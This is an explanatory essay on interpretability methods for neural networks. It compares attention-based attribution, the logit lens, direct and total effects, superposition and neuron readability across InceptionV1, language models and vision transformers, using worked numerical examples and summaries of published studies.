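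Suppose queries, keys and values are single numbers, and an attention head is computing its output at the second of two tokens. The first token is either "Mary", with a key of 1, or "Not", with a key of 0. The second is either "herself", with a query of 2.2, or "and", with a query of 0. The second token's key and value are 0 in both cases.

| Prompt | Score of the first token | Attention to the first token |
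|---|---|---|
| "Mary herself" | 2.2 × 1 = 2.2 | 0.9 |
| "Mary and" | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.5 |
| "Not herself" | 2.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 |

The head's weights are the same in all three rows, but the connection from the first position to the second is 0.9 on one prompt and 0.5 on the others. A convolutional filter would use the same number on every prompt.

This is why a score computed with frozen attention weights cannot explain why a head attended where it did. If "Mary" has a value of 1 and "herself" has a value of 0, the head outputs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on "Mary herself". With the attention weights frozen, "Mary" gets a score of 0.9 and "herself" gets 0. But replacing "herself" with "and" lowers the output to 0.5, so "herself" has an effect of 0.4 that the frozen score misses. Attribution graphs have this gap. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026)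 also holds attention weights fixed when computing scores, so its circuits have the same gap.

Leaving attention unfrozen only partly solves the problem. In the example, the gradient of the output with respect to the query is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Multiplying it by the query of 2.2 gives about 0.2, half the real effect. With a query of 5, the attention to "Mary" would be 0.993 and the real effect 0.49, but the estimate would fall to 0.03. This is another case of saturation, since the more firmly a head attends to one token, the less can be learned from a single gradient about why. Replacing the token and rerunning the model avoids this problem.

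Attention can also move information across long distances in fewer layers than convolution. A three-by-three filter reaches one pixel in each direction, so information needs ten such layers to travel ten pixels, unless the network shrinks the image along the way. An attention head can fetch information from a thousand tokens back in one layer. Circuit diagrams reflect this difference. The diagram of a curve circuit applies anywhere in an image, whereas Arora, Wu and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two separate parts of a circuit.

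### What the residual stream makes possible

At each token position, a layer of a transformer updates the residual stream by addition:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The model multiplies the final state by its output matrix to get the logits. Apart from a normalisation step just before the end, each logit is therefore the sum of one term for the token's starting vector and one for every component.

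The logit lens, one of the tools in the Pando experiments, applies the same matrix to an intermediate state. Suppose three layers add 0.5, −1 and 4 to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", starting from 0. The lens then reads 0.5 after the first layer, −0.5 after the second and 3.5 after the third. Only the last reading strongly favors "Mary". Each layer's direct contribution is the change in the reading from before that layer to after it.

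A layer can also compute something important that the lens doesn't show, so an unchanged reading is poor evidence that nothing relevant has happened yet. For example, some heads in GPT-2 small record that a name is repeated, and later heads use this information to decide where to attend. Training doesn't require the earlier heads to write it in a form that the output matrix would turn into "Mary" or "John".

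InceptionV1 has no equivalent of the lens, because each layer replaces the previous layer's output with a new set of grids, and the final weights fit only the last set. Like a transformer, ResNet-50 adds each block's output to a running total, but it sets negative totals to zero after each addition and changes the size of its vectors several times, so its logits are not a simple sum of one term per block.

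The residual stream also lets researchers separate a component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logits, from its indirect effect, which comes from changing what later components do. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and when a researcher removes it, a backup head that had been adding nothing starts to add 1.5. The direct effect is 2, but the total effect is only 0.5, because the indirect effect is −1.5. Activation patching measures the total effect, so this head would appear fairly unimportant. In InceptionV1, a unit in an early layer has no direct effect on the logits, because its output reaches them only through later layers.

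The distinction between direct and total effects also matters for the connections within a circuit. If neuron A affects neuron C only through neuron B, a graph of total effects will still show a connection from A to C, counting the same influence twice. Arora, Wu and colleagues compared graphs of direct and total effects in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject. To isolate direct effects, they stopped gradients from flowing through the MLP blocks in between. The direct version did better than both the total version and integrated gradients. It preserved over 80% of the model's behaviour with about 10% of the candidate connections.

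### Attention weights as a saliency map

Attention weights are easy to use as a saliency map because they are never negative, they add up to 1, and the model already computes them, so nobody has to choose a baseline. But they show only where a head reads from, not whether it raises or lowers a token's logit. In the circuit for Mary and John, the name movers and the negative name movers both attend to "Mary", but the first group raises that name's logit and the second lowers it.

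In 2019, language researchers had a well-known debate about attention, mostly over an older kind of model. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the vectors to make a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

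The agreement test used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put the words in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.44 on film reviews and −0.02 on one question-answering task. Attention's agreement with the effect of leaving out each word was similarly weak. But in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, τ was about 0.67 on the film reviews and 0.68 on the question-answering task.

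The contrast suggests a reason for the disagreement. In an LSTM, the vector for "was" can contain information about a nearby "waste", so a model that attends to "was" may be using information about "waste". Transformers mix tokens in every layer, so the problem is probably worse in their later layers. The gradients were also incomplete, because Jain and Wallace did not let them flow through the calculation of the attention weights and so left out each word's effect on those weights.

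For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". They found other weights that emphasised different words, such as "was", but left the predicted score at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights in this review typically changed the score by only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the agreement test convincing but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, which does not show that any trained model would attend that way. The film reviews averaged 179 words and the model had to produce only one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights gave the same result. On two news datasets, attention was hardly needed. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score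 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them, so manipulating the weights there is weak evidence about whether attention can explain a model that needs it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained adversarial models to give the same predictions as the original but attend differently:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ pushes the attention weights further from the original model's. On the task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, one model trained this way had the same F1 score as the original, 0.775, with clearly different attention. To test whether its attention was equally informative, the researchers gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. The table gives that network's F1 scores.

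| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped on every task, so they carry information about which words matter. The adversarial weights were worse than equal weights on both review tasks. The diabetes comparison is slightly unfair because the adversarial model in this table used a larger λ and its F1 score had dropped to 0.690.

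Both papers make a correct point. Trained attention tends to pick out useful words, but a high weight does not establish that a word caused the prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against treating attention as the one faithful explanation. Circuit researchers need evidence of causation, so when Wang and colleagues saw the name mover heads attending to "Mary", they treated this as a hypothesis and tested it on the heads' weights.

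Researchers have also tried to improve attention maps. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a method that accounts for the size of the vectors that attention weights multiply. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.2, which is larger than the 0.009 contributed by a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.01. The paper also cites researchers who ask why attention should be made faithful when saliency methods already exist. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), later work found that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task. The 2024 paper also cites evidence that attention in transformers follows the syntax of sentences, which would make it more useful for describing a model in general than for explaining one prediction.

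### Whether neurons are readable only in image networks

Circuit researchers often say that single neurons are interpretable in image networks but not in language models, which is why they turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Davies and Khakzar compare the hope of finding one neuron per concept to the "gnostic cell" of neuroscience, which fires only for a specific concept, such as one's grandmother. Superposition is the usual explanation for why this hope fails.

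A two-number activation can illustrate how superposition works. Suppose a network represents three properties with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and reads each property by taking the activation's inner product with its direction and setting negative results to 0. If only the first property is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and their readings are only 0.5 each. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is 0. The arrangement therefore works well for properties that rarely occur together. The first number in the activation changes with all three properties, so no single concept describes it.

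Nothing in this example is specific to language. It may matter more in language models, because they have to handle a huge number of rare topics, but photographs contain many rare things too.

#### Superposition in InceptionV1

The original circuits researchers already knew that some InceptionV1 neurons respond to unrelated things. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton gives examples of what SAEs find in such neurons. One early neuron that the original researchers couldn't categorise contributes to features for brightness gradients in several orientations, for colour contrast, and for edges or stripes at a certain angle, even if their position varies slightly. Another had seemed to detect curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained the SAE with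 a stronger sparsity penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, so the third feature's response to both curves was probably a failure of the SAE.

Some features are also spread over parts of the network that researchers had treated as separate. InceptionV1 processes each layer in parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and researchers knew that curve detectors were concentrated in the five-by-five branch of one layer. Gorton first trained SAEs on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one. In a later SAE trained on the whole layer, no feature was entirely in the five-by-five branch, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of features spread across layers. Gorton describes her own results as very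 early and does not try to show systematically that they are typical, but they are enough to refute the idea that superposition occurs only in language models.

#### A human test of image neurons

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people understand 767 single units across nine image networks. It used the same kind of test as Borowski and colleagues, in which people look at example images and choose which of two photographs activates a unit more. About 30 people judged each unit.

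People were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks when the examples were photographs. Larger networks were no easier to understand, even though they have more units to share among their features. InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine, scored higher than the newest architectures, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

These scores come from an easy version of the task, in which one photograph activated the unit about as strongly as any in the dataset and the other about as weakly as any. For two of the networks, the researchers also used slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and it was close to chance when the examples were synthetic images. People can therefore recognise what activates an image neuron most strongly, but they have a much poorer idea of how it responds to other images.

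#### Which numbers in a transformer count as neurons

The other half of the claim, that neurons in language models are unreadable, depends partly on what counts as a neuron. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it would not change the model's behaviour, apart from details of how some models normalise the stream. The coordinates of the hidden activations inside an MLP block do matter, because the block applies a non-linear function to each one separately. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to 0 turns the activation (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the activation by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis.

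Earlier comparisons of neurons with SAEs often used the outputs of MLP blocks, where a matrix has already mixed the hidden activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, which made circuits about a hundred times smaller on the subject–verb task in Llama 3.1 8B. With RelP scores, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's behaviour when everything else was set to its average, and setting those neurons to their averages instead removed nearly all of it. These circuits were about as small as the ones made of SAE features and did not need the SAE's uninterpreted error terms. The choice of activations may also partly explain why, in an earlier result on Pythia-70M, preserving half of the behaviour took 1,500 neurons.

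A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The same researchers asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the strength of the "state" group did not change the top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

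The steering results are good evidence that some neurons have a role people can describe. But selecting 23 neurons for their clear descriptions was bound to make the circuit look easy to understand, and it leaves 234 neurons unexplained. Arora, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They hope to solve this with better descriptions and better ways of grouping neurons.

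The contrast between readable image neurons and unreadable language neurons is exaggerated. Nobody can use these studies to rank the two kinds of neuron precisely by readability, because Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people predict a unit's activations, while Arora, Wu and colleagues measured how few neurons preserve a behaviour.

### Vision transformers as a test case

A vision transformer has a language model's architecture but takes images as input. One common version, ViT-B/16, cuts an image into a 14-by-14 grid and treats each of the 196 patches as a token. Comparing vision transformers with convolutional networks and language models helps separate the effects of architecture from the effects of text.

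| | Convolutional image classifier | Vision transformer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a slightly altered input still a valid input? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a researcher easily make a natural counterfactual? | No | No | Often, by swapping a word |
| Does the model produce its answer in one step? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the input determine which positions communicate? | No | Yes | Yes |
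| Can the output matrix read intermediate states? | Not in InceptionV1 | Yes | Yes |

The vision transformer matches the convolutional classifier in the first three rows, so those differences come from text and the task of generating it. It matches the language model in the last two rows, so those differences come from the architecture. Gradients with respect to pixels are as meaningful in a vision transformer as in InceptionV1, but a score that holds attention fixed misses the input's effect on attention, as it does in GPT-2.

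Feature visualisation is hard for language models because words cannot change gradually, but it also poses problems for vision transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues left these models out of their tests of synthetic images because there was no generally accepted way to make such images for them, and they thought one step of the best-known proposal was hard to justify. Researchers had developed the standard method largely on InceptionV1, and being able to change an image gradually does not guarantee that the method will work on other models.

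The human test of single neurons gives little evidence that transformers are inherently harder to interpret. The vision transformers scored slightly below InceptionV1, but so did ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The change in interpretability across layers seemed to depend on training rather than architecture. In both a ResNet and a vision transformer trained on 400 million captioned images, units in later layers were much easier to understand than units in early ones. The trend was far weaker in the same two architectures trained on the smaller ImageNet dataset. The two kinds of training differed in both task and amount of data, so either could be the cause.

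The gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses also appears outside text. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* found it in transformers that counted objects in images. The residual stream is a likely explanation. Layers add to it without erasing what is already there, so information can remain at a position after the model has stopped using it.

Arora and colleagues also tried Matryoshka Attribution, their method for learning a ranking of components, on ViT-B/16, using one photograph of a dog and a cat. The model's logit was 8.14 for basenji, a breed of dog, and 7.59 for Siamese cat. The method ranked the image's 196 patches by how much they helped to preserve the difference between these two logits when each remaining patch was replaced by its own average colour. Training took about 30 seconds.

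The dog's face and paws ranked highest and the cat's face and ears lowest. Keeping only the top 2% of patches, about four of them, was enough for the model to rank basenji first. The ranking beat AttnLRP, SmoothGrad and two other methods on a measure of how well the top patches preserve the logit difference. However, the method had trained on that same image to increase that same difference, and the paper claims only that the algorithm carries over to vision transformers. With this baseline, a patch of a single colour is identical to its replacement, so the method can't detect whether the patch matters. The experiment ranked parts of the input rather than the model's heads and neurons, so it produced a saliency map, not a circuit.
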